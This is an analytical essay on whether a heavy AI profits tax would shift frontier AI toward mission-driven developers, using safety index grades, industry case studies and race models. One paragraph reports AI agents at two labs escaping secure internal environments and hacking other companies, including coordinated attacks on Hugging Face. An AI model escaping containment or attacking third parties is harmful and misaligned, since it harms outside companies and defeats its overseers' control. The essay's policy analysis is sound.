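If weaker profit motives make developers safer, companies that profess a mission should already behave better than others. The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is based on the premise that competition may reward profits over safety. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but an independent panel of seven experts grades the companies, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

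The 2025 column below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The 2026 scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The leading companies' letter grades come from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and the ranks come from the institute.

| Developer | Purpose and control | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
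| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; founders and a trust | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66), 1st |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation; a foundation appoints the board | C (2.10) | C (2.28), 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | Laboratory with a mission inside a commercial group | C− (1.76) | C (2.01), 3rd |
| Meta | Commercial group; founder | D (1.06) | 4th |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX; founder | D (1.23) | F, 7th |
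| DeepSeek | Founder with his own hedge fund | F (0.37) | F |
| Mistral | French company with outside investors | Not graded | F, last |

The two companies with the most formal commitments to a mission came first and second in both years. But Google DeepMind, which belongs to an advertising company, is close behind OpenAI, and the gap shrank. The results at the bottom of the table are harder to reconcile with the theory. Musk founded xAI with the stated aim of understanding the universe, and DeepSeek's founder paid for its early models without outside investors. Both companies got failing grades, so freedom from investors evidently doesn't make a developer cautious.

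The grades partly measure openness, because the panel relies on what companies publish and on a survey. Only five of the eight companies in the winter edition answered the survey, according to Fortune (2025). A secretive developer that tested its models thoroughly could still score badly. A company's country also affects its grade. The institute attributes the ratings of two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, largely to China's regulations.

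All four companies from outside the United States ranked below Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A tax that covered only American developers and slowed them all would help competitors that the panel considers less safe.

A more direct test favours the mission-led companies more clearly. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on xAI's and Google's could each be broken for under $300. Google could have afforded better safeguards. The technology was also available, since FAR.AI published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use.

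This is good evidence that some developers take more care than others to prevent misuse, although it covers only four models. It is weaker evidence of why they take that care, because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell to large businesses, which may not want to buy from a company whose chatbot helped someone make a weapon.

The same two companies have also had serious accidents. *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), describes how AI agents at both companies reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. In July, OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The companies' missions did not prevent these accidents, though this doesn't prove that they were more careless than their rivals, because developers of very capable agents have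 more opportunities for this kind of accident.

Whether a developer keeps a promise to stop is better evidence of how much its mission matters when following it becomes expensive. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main reason was a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what every frontier developer does and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

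Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred an open retreat to a silent one. He found the same attitude in the company's October securities filing. As he reads it, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but thinks other measures to control the pace of AI must apply to the whole industry. He also reads it as showing that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. Companies write such filings for investors, and he thought Anthropic had played down the dangers and what it would sacrifice for safety in this one.

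Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. It says all four companies also once banned military uses of their models and now seek defence work. Two of the four are public benefit corporations and two belong to commercial groups, so the type of company made little difference on these questions. The panel advised OpenAI, among other things, to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

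Supporters of a heavy tax could find some support in Anthropic's explanation. If Anthropic races mainly because others do, it might slow down once a tax made the others less eager. That depends on the rivals wanting money. A rival that wants power would keep going, and Anthropic would have the same reason as before to keep up.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have missions, but they also have investors, paying customers and many employees who care about safety, and any of these could explain their higher scores. Following one company as its profit incentives changed would be a better test. OpenAI came close to providing one when it removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025. Its score rose from 2.10 the summer before to 2.28 the summer after, although the theory predicts a fall. But the old cap was so high that removing it may have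 changed few decisions, and Google DeepMind's score rose by slightly more without such a change.

### Caution, power and the same discount

Less profit would leave better motives only if the other motives are good. In *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, Valentinov (2006) describes removing the profit motive as a way for organisations to serve non-monetary motives directly, through a mission. Most people would approve of the mission of a hospital or an orchestra. In AI, motives other than profit include wanting to prevent disasters, but also wanting to control the most powerful technology in the world. Someone might even want to build a successor to humanity and see it take over.

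The formula for safety also applies to these people, because the tax makes safety and training runs cheaper by the same amount. If a founder values the glory of each extra training run as highly as the cautious founder valued each unit of safety, a 40% tax will raise the number of runs from 3 to 5. Whether the tax makes the world safer depends on which founder is in charge and how much money it leaves them to spend.

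A tax could even drive out cautious developers first, because caution costs money. Take two stand-alone developers that both value taking part at b = 3. One spends 10 on a one-in-five chance of 60, and the other spends 11 on the same chance because it does more testing. Without loss relief, the first stays at tax rates up to 50%, but the second leaves at about 41%. At a rate of 45%, only the less careful one remains. The cautious founder may also have misgivings about building such systems at all, which would lower b and lead the developer to leave at an even lower tax rate.

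The forum post's plan to leave non-profit research untaxed would not solve this. A charity's charter stops its founder from taking the profits, but the founder may still decide what the AI is for. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, founders who care more about quality tend to prefer the non-profit form, but a billionaire who wanted power and didn't need dividends might prefer it too. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* argues that the form is a poor signal of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy provider can give up even less by adopting it than a trustworthy one would.

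The Windfall Clause acknowledges that its proposal would share out the profits from advanced AI but leave the technology in private hands, and that it largely avoids the question of who should be in charge. An ordinary profits tax would also leave control unchanged. Sanders's tax in shares is an exception because it would take votes as well as money, and a founder who wanted power would mind losing votes most.

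## What taxes and profits have done to the mix of participants elsewhere

No country has taxed AI profits heavily enough, or for long enough, to show who would leave. Other industries offer some evidence because they also mix people who want money with people who want something else, and their taxes or profits have changed substantially. The most useful cases are inventors, hospitals, newspapers and North Sea oil companies. They bear on the first two steps in the argument, that a tax lowers the return enough to change who takes part and that the people who came for the money leave first.

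### Inventors in companies and inventors on their own

People often imagine that great inventors care little about money. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) cites Edwin Land of Polaroid and William Shockley of Bell Labs as examples of this image, then tests whether it holds for inventors in general. Its main data cover 1.74 million American inventors between 1940 and 2000. States changed their taxes at different times and by different amounts, so the economists could compare patenting in states that raised taxes with that in other states.

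They found that a higher corporate tax was associated with fewer patents and a smaller share of patents belonging to companies. On their main estimate, raising the combined federal and state rate from 45% to 50% would reduce companies' share of a state's patents by about 5.5 percentage points, from an average of 72%. The fall is only about 1.6 points when they compare each state with itself ten years earlier, which removes more of the other changes that accompany tax changes. Both estimates show a shift towards independent inventors, as the claim would predict.

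Records of individual inventors seem to show the same pattern. When companies kept 1% less of their profits after tax, inventors employed by companies produced about 0.5% fewer patents. Independent inventors showed no statistically significant response.

The corporate tax probably shifted the mix towards independent inventors because they mostly pay personal income tax instead, not because they cared less about money. If anything, they cared more about it than company inventors did. When personal income tax left inventors with 1% less of their income, independents produced 4.1% fewer patents, compared with 1.1% fewer for inventors in companies.

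The estimate of how independent inventors respond to the corporate tax is also very imprecise. Its margin of error includes the response of company inventors, so the data can't establish that the two groups differ.

A tax on AI profits would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic as well as on Google and Meta. It would create a lightly taxed group like the independent inventors only if Congress exempted some developers, such as non-profit laboratories. The shift in patents is therefore better evidence about the effects of exemptions than about the effects of developers' motives.

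Akcigit and colleagues conclude that almost all of the corporate tax's effect on a state's innovation came from people and companies moving to other states. The tax affected where company inventors chose to live much more than how much they invented. The effect was much smaller for federal taxes, which nobody could avoid by moving to another state.

An AI developer could leave the United States to avoid a federal tax, but it would have to find enough electricity and chips abroad and persuade its researchers to move. Inventors were less sensitive to personal taxes in places where many others worked in their field, and AI researchers are unusually concentrated around San Francisco. So the patent evidence supports the first link only modestly for a national tax. The response also appears to have weakened, since both personal and corporate taxes had smaller effects on individual inventors after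 1970.

### Why the best inventors may stay

A tax might also select participants by ability. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million American inventors. The median inventor earned $114,000 a year in their forties, while the top 1% earned more than $1.6 million and collected 22% of all inventors' income. The inventors with the most-cited patents also earned the most, averaging more than $1 million a year.

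The economists built a model of career choice to match these incomes. In one version, people know how good they would be at inventing and compare what they would earn from it with a fixed wage in another job. Suppose the other job pays $100,000. Someone who could earn $150,000 by inventing would keep only $90,000 after a 40% tax, and so takes the other job. A star who could earn $1 million would keep $600,000 and still choose to invent.

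When incomes in the model are as unequal as those in the data, a 40% tax cuts the number of inventors by 48%. Innovation, weighted by quality, falls by only 12.5%, because the people who leave are the ones who would have contributed least.

The stars stay because inventing still pays them far better than anything else, whether or not they love science, and the same could happen among AI developers. The earlier project costs 10 and brings in 60 if it succeeds, with a 40% tax and no loss relief. A profit-seeking developer with a 30% chance of success has an expected gain of 8 before tax and 2 after it, so it stays. A committed developer with b = 3 but only a 15% chance has an expected gain, including b, of 2 before tax and −1 after it, so it leaves. In this example the tax favours the developer more likely to succeed, whatever its motive.

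Bell and his co-authors state that they have no direct evidence for their model's forecasts, and there is some reason to doubt the forecast that higher taxes drive out the weakest inventors. If those inventors left, the average quality of the remaining work should rise, by about two-thirds in the model with a 40% tax. Akcigit and his co-authors found that higher taxes left the average quality of patents roughly unchanged. The two results are not strictly in conflict, because the model describes people choosing a career, while the patent data cover people who are already inventors.

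Taxes also matter little in a version of the model where people can't tell in advance whether they will succeed. Someone with a small chance of making $10 million will probably still try if the prize falls to $9 million, because the last million adds much less to their happiness than the first. This result is almost the opposite of the earlier argument that a tax without loss relief hits long shots hardest.

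Inventors and investors bear risk differently. An inventor stakes years of a career on one outcome, and if it succeeds, the last million dollars of a large fortune adds little to their life. An investment fund with shares in a hundred companies cares about its average return, so losing a million dollars from its one big winner matters as much as losing a million anywhere else. Bell and colleagues therefore give some reason to think that talented researchers would stay in AI after a tax, but not that investors would keep paying for the computers they use.

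### Hospitals, gyms and care homes

Unlike non-profit hospitals, for-profit hospitals in the United States normally pay income and property taxes. If taxes drive out people who want profit, non-profits should have a larger market share where taxes are higher. Hansmann's 1987 comparison of American states found this pattern in several service industries. Gulley and Santerre (1993) followed hospitals over time in *The Effect of Tax Exemption on the Market Share of Nonprofit Hospitals* and found the same pattern for both state corporate income taxes and local property taxes.

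An earlier study of Tennessee, Chang and Tuckman's *Do Higher Property Tax Rates Increase the Market Share of Nonprofit Hospitals?* (1990), found that counties with higher property taxes were more likely to have only one hospital, but that this hospital was no more likely to be a non-profit. The tax seems to have reduced the number of hospitals without changing the mix of non-profit and other hospitals.

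These studies share a weakness as a guide to AI, because the non-profits in them were exempt from tax. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which pay corporate tax like any other company. The closest hospital equivalent would be a tax on both for-profit and non-profit owners.

Harrison and Seim (2018), in *Nonprofit tax exemptions, for-profit competition, and spillovers to community services*, estimated what such a tax would do to gyms in the United States. The main non-profit gyms there belong to the YMCA, which had a branch in about 42% of the local markets they studied. They used data on where gyms had opened to estimate how population, income, competitors and property taxes affect the decision to open. They then predicted that if the YMCA had to pay the same taxes as a commercial gym, the number of markets with a YMCA gym would fall by 26%. Commercial gyms would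 not fill the gap, because the two kinds mostly serve different customers.

So tax can still affect an organisation that has a mission. The YMCA wants to serve families, but a new branch still has to cover its costs. This supports the argument that an ideologically driven developer needs money as much as a commercial one does.

Harrison and Seim also point out a weakness in the older studies. A higher tax on commercial firms does not directly change an exempt non-profit's costs, so it can help non-profits open only if it drives out commercial rivals whose customers would accept a non-profit instead. In nursing-home research they cite, commercial homes were more likely to open where there was no non-profit, but non-profits were no more likely to open where there was no commercial home. In day care, neither kind seemed to respond to the other. If AI worked in the same way, committed developers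 would make up a larger share after profit-seekers left, but their number would not increase.

When Florida ended the property-tax exemption for non-profit assisted-living homes, the effect was smaller than the one predicted for gyms. *Now You're Tax-Exempt, Now You're Not* (2020) reports essentially no effect on how the homes operated, apart from weak evidence that they cut their spending. The findings may differ because it is easier to discourage someone from starting than to make them stop. The gym study is about opening new branches, while the Florida homes already had their buildings and residents.

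### Who leaves when an industry shrinks

A fall in demand may be a better test than a tax on one kind of owner, because it reduces every owner's income. Between 1980 and 1999, the number of days Americans spent in general hospitals fell by 45%, but the number of beds fell by only 25%. In *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry*, Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan (2003) asked whether non-profit owners were keeping beds that nobody needed.

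The study used changes in the local elderly population between 1985 and 1994 as a measure of demand. Where that population fell by 1%, commercial hospitals cut their capacity by 0.146%, public hospitals by 0.110%, religious non-profits by 0.109% and non-religious non-profits by 0.043%, after allowing for differences between areas. Commercial hospitals were thus more than three times as responsive as non-religious non-profits, and the order of the four groups is the one the second link predicts.

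The effect is small, however. Suppose the two kinds of hospital each have half of the beds in an area, and the area's elderly population halves. If these estimates held for such a large change, the commercial share would fall from 50% to only about 48%. Nine years may be too short to see the full effect, since hospital buildings last for decades, but a frontier AI race may not last much longer than nine years.

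The reason non-profits stay may also have little to do with belief. *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hansmann 1996) compares two hospitals that each have $100 million of assets and pay 50% tax on their profits. The commercial hospital earns $15 million, a 7.5% return after tax, which is just enough to satisfy its investors. The non-profit is badly run and earns only $6 million, a 3% return after tax. But because it has no investors to pay, it can use that 3% to expand every year and might eventually drive its better-run rival out of business.

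Raising the tax in this example to 70% would leave the commercial hospital with 4.5%, and its owners would want to sell. The non-profit would still have 1.8% and could keep growing. It survives the higher tax because nobody can take the capital out. Its managers needn't be ideologically driven and may just like running a large hospital.

Some AI developers have capital that is trapped in a similar way. Anthropic's shareholders cannot make it return their investment or choose most of its directors. If it chose to keep operating through years of poor returns, it would resemble Hansmann's second hospital. But it would need new money for each generation of models, whereas a hospital can use the same building for 40 years.

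Religious hospitals, which might be expected to have the strongest sense of mission, lost 32.5% of their beds over the nine years, compared with 21.4% for commercial hospitals and 20% for other non-profits, before adjusting for location. Hansmann and colleagues had expected religious hospitals to give up beds more readily, because a church acts rather like an owner and has other uses for the money. AI founders who want to prevent disasters might reason the same way. If racing became expensive, they could close the laboratory and spend the money on safety research or political campaigns, an alternative that founders whose cause is winning the race don't have.

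Growth, unlike decline, favors commercial providers. Hansmann cites evidence that they expand much faster than non-profits when demand for a service rises quickly, partly because they can sell shares. AI has been growing very fast, so for-profit developers should for now be gaining ground on those that rely on donations. A tax might slow that gain without reversing it.

Owners can also change their legal form. Between 1985 and 1994, 37 non-religious non-profit hospitals in the study became commercial and 22 went the other way, probably because they had become less profitable. *The Convergence Between For-Profit and Nonprofit Hospitals in the United States* models hospitals as having identical aims and choosing the legal form whose taxes and rules suit them best. If that is right, a rise in the non-profit share may mean only that the same people are operating under a different legal form.

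When California changed the financial incentives for its hospitals, non-profits with many commercial hospitals nearby responded significantly more than non-profits with few, according to *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals*. Competition may have forced the first group to care about money, although hospitals with commercial neighbours may differ in other ways. If competition was the cause, ideologically driven developers might respond less to economic incentives once their commercial rivals had gone.

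### Newspapers and their political backers

American newspapers became less partisan as the industry became more profitable. For much of the nineteenth century, politicians paid for newspapers and used them for publicity. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) reports that the share of daily papers in American cities calling themselves independent of any party rose from 11% in 1870 to 62% in 1920.

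Gentzkow and colleagues attribute the change to technology, which made papers larger and competition between them stiffer. A publisher who could reach a whole city had more to lose by offending half of it. The trend alone doesn't prove this, since much else changed in those 50 years, including politics.

The economist Maria Petrova (2011) compared different places in the 1880s. Where advertising brought in more money, both existing and new newspapers were more likely to be independent. Independent newspapers might have attracted advertisers, rather than the other way round, so she also used local restrictions on outdoor advertising and on handing out newspapers. She found a similar result with these restrictions, which affected what a newspaper could charge for advertisements but had no obvious connection with its politics.

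This is the best evidence that profit can displace ideology. Applying it to a tax on AI profits, however, means assuming the effect also works in reverse, and a tax on profit is not the same as a fall in revenue. A hypothetical newspaper shows the difference. It costs 10 to run and would earn 20 from readers and advertisers if it were independent, for a profit of 10. Supporting a party would reduce that revenue by a quarter, leaving a profit of 5, but the party would pay it 4. The total of 9 is less than the profit from independence, so the publisher chooses independence.

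If revenue halved, independence would bring in 10 and leave no profit. Supporting the party would bring in 7.5 plus the party's 4, for a profit of 1.5, so the publisher would go back to the party. A 40% profits tax would not cause this switch. It would reduce the profit from independence from 10 to 6 and the profit from supporting the party from 9 to 5.4, so independence would still be more profitable.

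Now suppose that no party pays the publisher, who instead gets untaxable pleasure worth 4 from influencing elections. After the tax, independence is worth 6 and campaigning is worth 7 (3 in profit plus 4 in pleasure), so the publisher switches to campaigning. The newspaper evidence therefore applies to a profits tax only when the reward for ideology is untaxed, as it usually would be for a founder with a mission, but not for a developer whose backers paid it in taxable income.

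A newspaper's politics were also a poor guide to its owner's motives. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2012) studied American newspapers in the early twentieth century and found that readers preferred news that agreed with their views, and that papers chose their party partly to suit those readers and partly to stand out from rivals. In a Republican town with one Republican paper, a second paper could do well by also being Republican, but it could also make money by serving the neglected Democrats. Economic competition therefore increased the variety of political views on sale. Similarly, an AI developer might advertise its concern for safety because some customers will pay for it.

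More recently the industry's profits have fallen, which is closer to what a tax would do. American newspapers took in about $49 billion from advertising in 2006 and about $10 billion in 2022. Some rich people bought famous papers that commercial owners no longer wanted. Jeff Bezos paid $250 million for *The Washington Post* in 2013, and the biotechnology billionaire Patrick Soon-Shiong bought the *Los Angeles Times* in 2018. But Alden Global Capital, an investment firm known mainly for cutting its papers' costs, bought hundreds of them. The shrinking industry attracted buyers who wanted influence as well as buyers who wanted whatever money was left.

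In a 1985 study of 511 large American corporations, the economists Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn argued that some businesses have "amenity potential", meaning that owners enjoy deciding what the business produces. They singled out newspapers, broadcasters and sports clubs, where an owner may gladly accept less profit for the chance to sway public opinion or win a championship. Because an owner needs a large stake to have that kind of control, they expected ownership to be more concentrated in these industries, and they found that it was.

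Frontier AI surely has considerable amenity potential, and a few founders control several of the leading developers. That fits the theory but doesn't prove that these founders would accept less profit. Demsetz and Lehn also found more concentrated ownership in companies whose fortunes were less stable, where close monitoring of managers is more valuable. AI is a very unstable industry, so purely commercial owners might want tight control too. Demsetz and Lehn did not study taxes or estimate how many owners of either kind would enter or leave if profits fell.

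### Selling up in the North Sea

In May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared, the British government added a 25% Energy Profits Levy to its existing 40% tax on North Sea oil and gas profits. It raised the levy to 35% in January 2023 and 38% in November 2024, bringing the total to 78%, and postponed the end date three times, from 2025 to 2030. Few oil companies have a cause that would keep them in the North Sea at a loss, so the levy shows how a profit tax affects an industry in which nearly all the participants want profit.

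Some producers left or began to leave. Harbour Energy, then Britain's largest producer, made about $2.5 billion before tax in 2022 and $8 million after tax, partly because it had to record a large one-off charge for future levy payments. It cut jobs in Aberdeen and bought most of the German company Wintershall Dea, whose fields were largely in Norway and other countries. The American company Apache announced in 2024 that it would stop producing in the British North Sea by the end of 2029, and blamed the levy and the cost of new emissions rules.

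More often, companies that wanted less exposure to Britain put their fields into a joint business. Eni of Italy handed most of its British fields to Ithaca Energy in 2024 in return for more than a third of Ithaca's shares. Shell and Equinor agreed to combine theirs in a new, equally owned company, and Repsol of Spain merged its British business with NEO Energy, which a private-equity firm owns. The new operators also sought profit. Several had a tax advantage, because past losses can reduce the permanent 40% tax, though not the levy. EnQuest, another British producer, had roughly $2 billion of unused losses and told investors that this made fields worth more to it than to their current owners.

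An oil producer that leaves sells its field to whoever values it most after tax, so the field stays in use. In the North Sea the buyer was often a specialist with lower costs or unused tax losses. In AI it could be a large technology group that can use the deductions. It could also be a rich founder with a mission, because a tax that lowers what ordinary investors will pay makes it cheaper for a committed buyer to outbid them. The *Washington Post* was sold in much that way, although its price had fallen because of declining advertising rather than a tax.

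The levy may not be the only cause. British oil output had been falling since 1999, and large companies had been selling old fields to smaller ones for years. The Labour government elected in 2024 also promised not to issue new exploration licences.

The headline tax rate can't fully explain why companies leave Britain, because Norway also taxes oil profits at 78% and Harbour chose to expand there. Norwegian fields have more oil left, but Norway also pays companies the tax value of their losses under its special oil tax and has kept its total rate the same for decades, while Britain changed its levy almost every year.

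The British levy wasn't especially harsh on new investment either. At first, a company with enough taxable profit could save about 91 pence in tax for every pound it invested, and after the government cut the allowances in November 2024 it could still save about 84 pence. A company that believed the rules would last should have found many projects worthwhile. Oil companies evidently doubted they would last, and AI investors might similarly doubt that Congress would keep a promise of generous loss relief.

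### How well the cases support the claim

| Case | Does a tax or lower profit change who takes part? | Do profit-seekers leave first? | Main difference from an AI profits tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company and independent inventors | Yes within states; much less nationally | Not shown: independents respond more to the tax they pay | Independents mostly escape corporate tax |
| Star inventors | Fewer inventors in the model, with little loss of innovation | No: the least able leave first | People risk a career, not billions in capital |
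| Hospital market shares | Usually, but not in Tennessee | Usually, where only they pay the tax | Non-profits are exempt |
| Gyms and assisted living | Fewer new non-profit gyms predicted; little change in Florida's homes | No: the tax falls on non-profits | Small local businesses |
| Hospitals losing patients | Yes, slowly | Yes, but religious hospitals also shrank quickly | Buildings last for decades |
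| Newspapers, 1870–1920 | Yes: higher profits brought more independent papers | Supported in reverse | Revenue rose; nobody cut a tax |
| North Sea oil and gas | Yes, alongside decline and political risk | Can't tell, as nearly all want profit | Companies had profits to tax at once |

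## Race speed and safety with fewer, more committed developers

The third part of the claim is that, if a profits tax left frontier AI to a few committed developers, they would have stronger reasons to race than the ones who left. Nobody can test this on real companies, but economists can vary the number of developers and the rewards of winning separately in models of contests and races.

### A contest decided by spending

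In economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A developer that spends 30 when the total is 100 wins 30% of the time, and the losers don't get their money back.

Suppose, for illustration, that four developers compete. Two are profit-seekers who value winning at V = 100. The other two are ideologically driven and value winning at 150, the sum of 100 in profit and 50 in b, which they get only if they win.

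Each developer keeps spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected gain. If it spends x and the total is X, one more dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², which is worth V(X − x)/X² to it. Setting this equal to 1 gives the developer's share of the total:

x/X = 1 − X/V

The shares must add up to 1, so with n active developers

X = (n − 1) / (sum of 1/V over the active developers)

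Here the sum is 2/100 + 2/150 = 1/30, so total race effort is 3 × 30 = 90. The two profit-seekers spend 9 each, and the two ideologically driven developers spend 36 each, together 80% of the total. Four profit-seekers would have spent 75 in total, so in this model commitment to winning speeds up the race.

Now suppose a government takes half of the winner's profit and allows no deduction for race spending. Winning is worth 50 to a profit-seeker and 50 + 50 = 100 to an ideologically driven developer. The two committed developers together spend 50. A profit-seeker's first dollar would then bring in only a dollar, so the profit-seekers drop out. The tax therefore cuts total race spending from 90 to 50.

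If developers can instead deduct all their race spending and get full loss relief, the government pays half of every dollar they spend, so the profit-seekers still race as if winning were worth 100. The committed developers race as if it were worth 100 + 50/0.5 = 200, because their b is untaxed. Their combined effort rises to 100, so the profit-seekers again have nothing to gain and drop out.

Both versions of the tax shift the mix of developers in the same way, because the mix depends only on how much more one type values winning than the other, and both versions raise that ratio from 1.5 to 2. Speed depends on how much a dollar of race spending costs the developer. Each committed developer spends 25 of its own money under either tax, but with full deductions the government adds another 25.

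| Illustrative case | Each profit-seeker spends | Each committed developer spends | Total race effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | 9 | 36 | 90 |
| Profit-seekers leave, with no tax | 0 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 50% tax, no deductions | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 50% tax, only the winner can deduct | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 50% tax, full deductions and loss relief | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The second row separates the selection effect from the effect of the tax on those who stay. If the profit-seekers simply left, the other two would each spend slightly more, but the total would still fall from 90 to 75. In this example, the change in who takes part slows the race, and the increase to 100 comes entirely from the government paying half the cost.

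A stand-alone developer without good loss relief is closest to the fourth row, where total effort is 80, a little below the level without a tax.

A shortage of cash could prevent the increase. Suppose the refunds arrive long after the spending, and the committed developers can't raise more than the 36 each they spent before the tax. The profit-seekers then face the same rivals and trade-off as before, so they stay and spend 9 each. Total effort remains at 90 and the mix of developers doesn't change, because a fully deductible tax removes profit-seekers only if their rivals spend more than before.

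Investors who want a return also limit total effort. When total effort is 100, each of the two committed developers spends 50 for an even chance of winning 100, so its investors just break even. With an 80% tax and full loss relief, the two developers would like to spend 175 in total. Each would spend 87.5 for an expected revenue of 50, and the government would cover 80% of the loss. Founders or patrons would have to give up the remaining 7.5 for the cause. If none were willing, total effort would stop at 100.

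The example also assumes that b depends on winning. Someone who mainly wants advanced AI to exist, whoever builds it, would spend no more on racing than a profit-seeker.

### A race decided by skipping precautions

Tullock's contest does not include danger, and a faster race is worse mainly if it is also less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.3 therefore beats a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

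A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe win than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum µ equally likely. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They then solve the race for three assumptions about what teams know:

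- With no information, teams don't know even their own capability, so all choose the same safety level, µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.
- With private information, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks.
- With public information, everyone knows everything. The leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and equals Δ/e up to 1.

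The private case is probably the most natural starting point for companies that keep their best models secret. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but the victory is also more likely to end in disaster. The chosen s balances the two effects. Averaging over the likely capability of the winner, with µ = 1, gives

disaster risk = 1 − n / ((n + 1)(1 + e(n − 1)))

The table applies this formula and the paper's other two to some illustrative fields of developers.

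| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With private information, a tax that reduced the field from five teams to three would lower the risk from 0.68 to 0.58 if enmity stayed at 0.4. If enmity among the remaining three rose to its maximum, the risk would be 0.75. The risk would return to 0.68 at an enmity of about 0.67. With two teams, the risk at maximum enmity would be 0.67, just below the original risk.

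However, having fewer teams sometimes raises the risk. When capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes mostly from a weak team winning, which is unlikely when many teams compete. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.4, the risk is 0.6% with five teams, 1.2% with three and 2.6% with two. These risks are all small, so the reversal matters much less than the effect at low µ.

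Two other assumptions in the model are that even the smallest lead decides the race and that only the winner's safety matters. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, relaxes both for two competitors. The paper finds that a race is generally less dangerous when luck matters more, because cutting corners on safety then gives less of an advantage. Enmity still makes the race more dangerous, especially when small leads decide it or when much of the danger comes from the loser's systems.

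### Whether a cause makes rivals into enemies

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed, but a tax might change it. Suppose a developer's controllers value avoiding disaster at 150, whoever wins, and expect another 100 in profit if they win. Their own victory is worth 250 to them and a rival's is worth 150. They lose 100 of the 250 if a rival wins, so their enmity is 0.4. A 50% tax on the profit reduces the value of their own victory to 200 and their enmity to 0.25.

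Controllers who also value winning at b = 50 have an enmity of 150/300 = 0.5 before the tax and 100/250 = 0.4 after it. Their enmity is higher than that of profit-seekers both before and after the tax, but their enmity after the tax only equals that of profit-seekers before it. Replacing five untaxed profit-seekers with three taxed enthusiasts would therefore give the safer result in the table, 0.58.

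A different cause could instead lower enmity. If the controllers' mission led them to value avoiding disaster at 900, with the same 100 in profit and no special wish to win, their enmity would be only 0.1. Someone who cared only about their own company's profits would get nothing from either a rival's victory or a disaster, so their enmity would be 1, the same as a fanatic's, and a profits tax would not lower it.

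The best-known promise of low enmity is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone. It also committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A company seeking only profit would have had little reason to promise this. But the promise didn't cover rivals that OpenAI considered careless, and OpenAI would have given up little by making it while no suitable rival was close.

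OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described this clause and the cap on investors' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap was meant to keep the company from trying to capture unlimited value and risking the deployment of something catastrophically dangerous. The argument for a heavy profits tax is much the same.

OpenAI has since moved away from both commitments. It removed the cap in 2025, and Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. It also proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI now seems to favour competing under common rules over helping a rival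 finish first.

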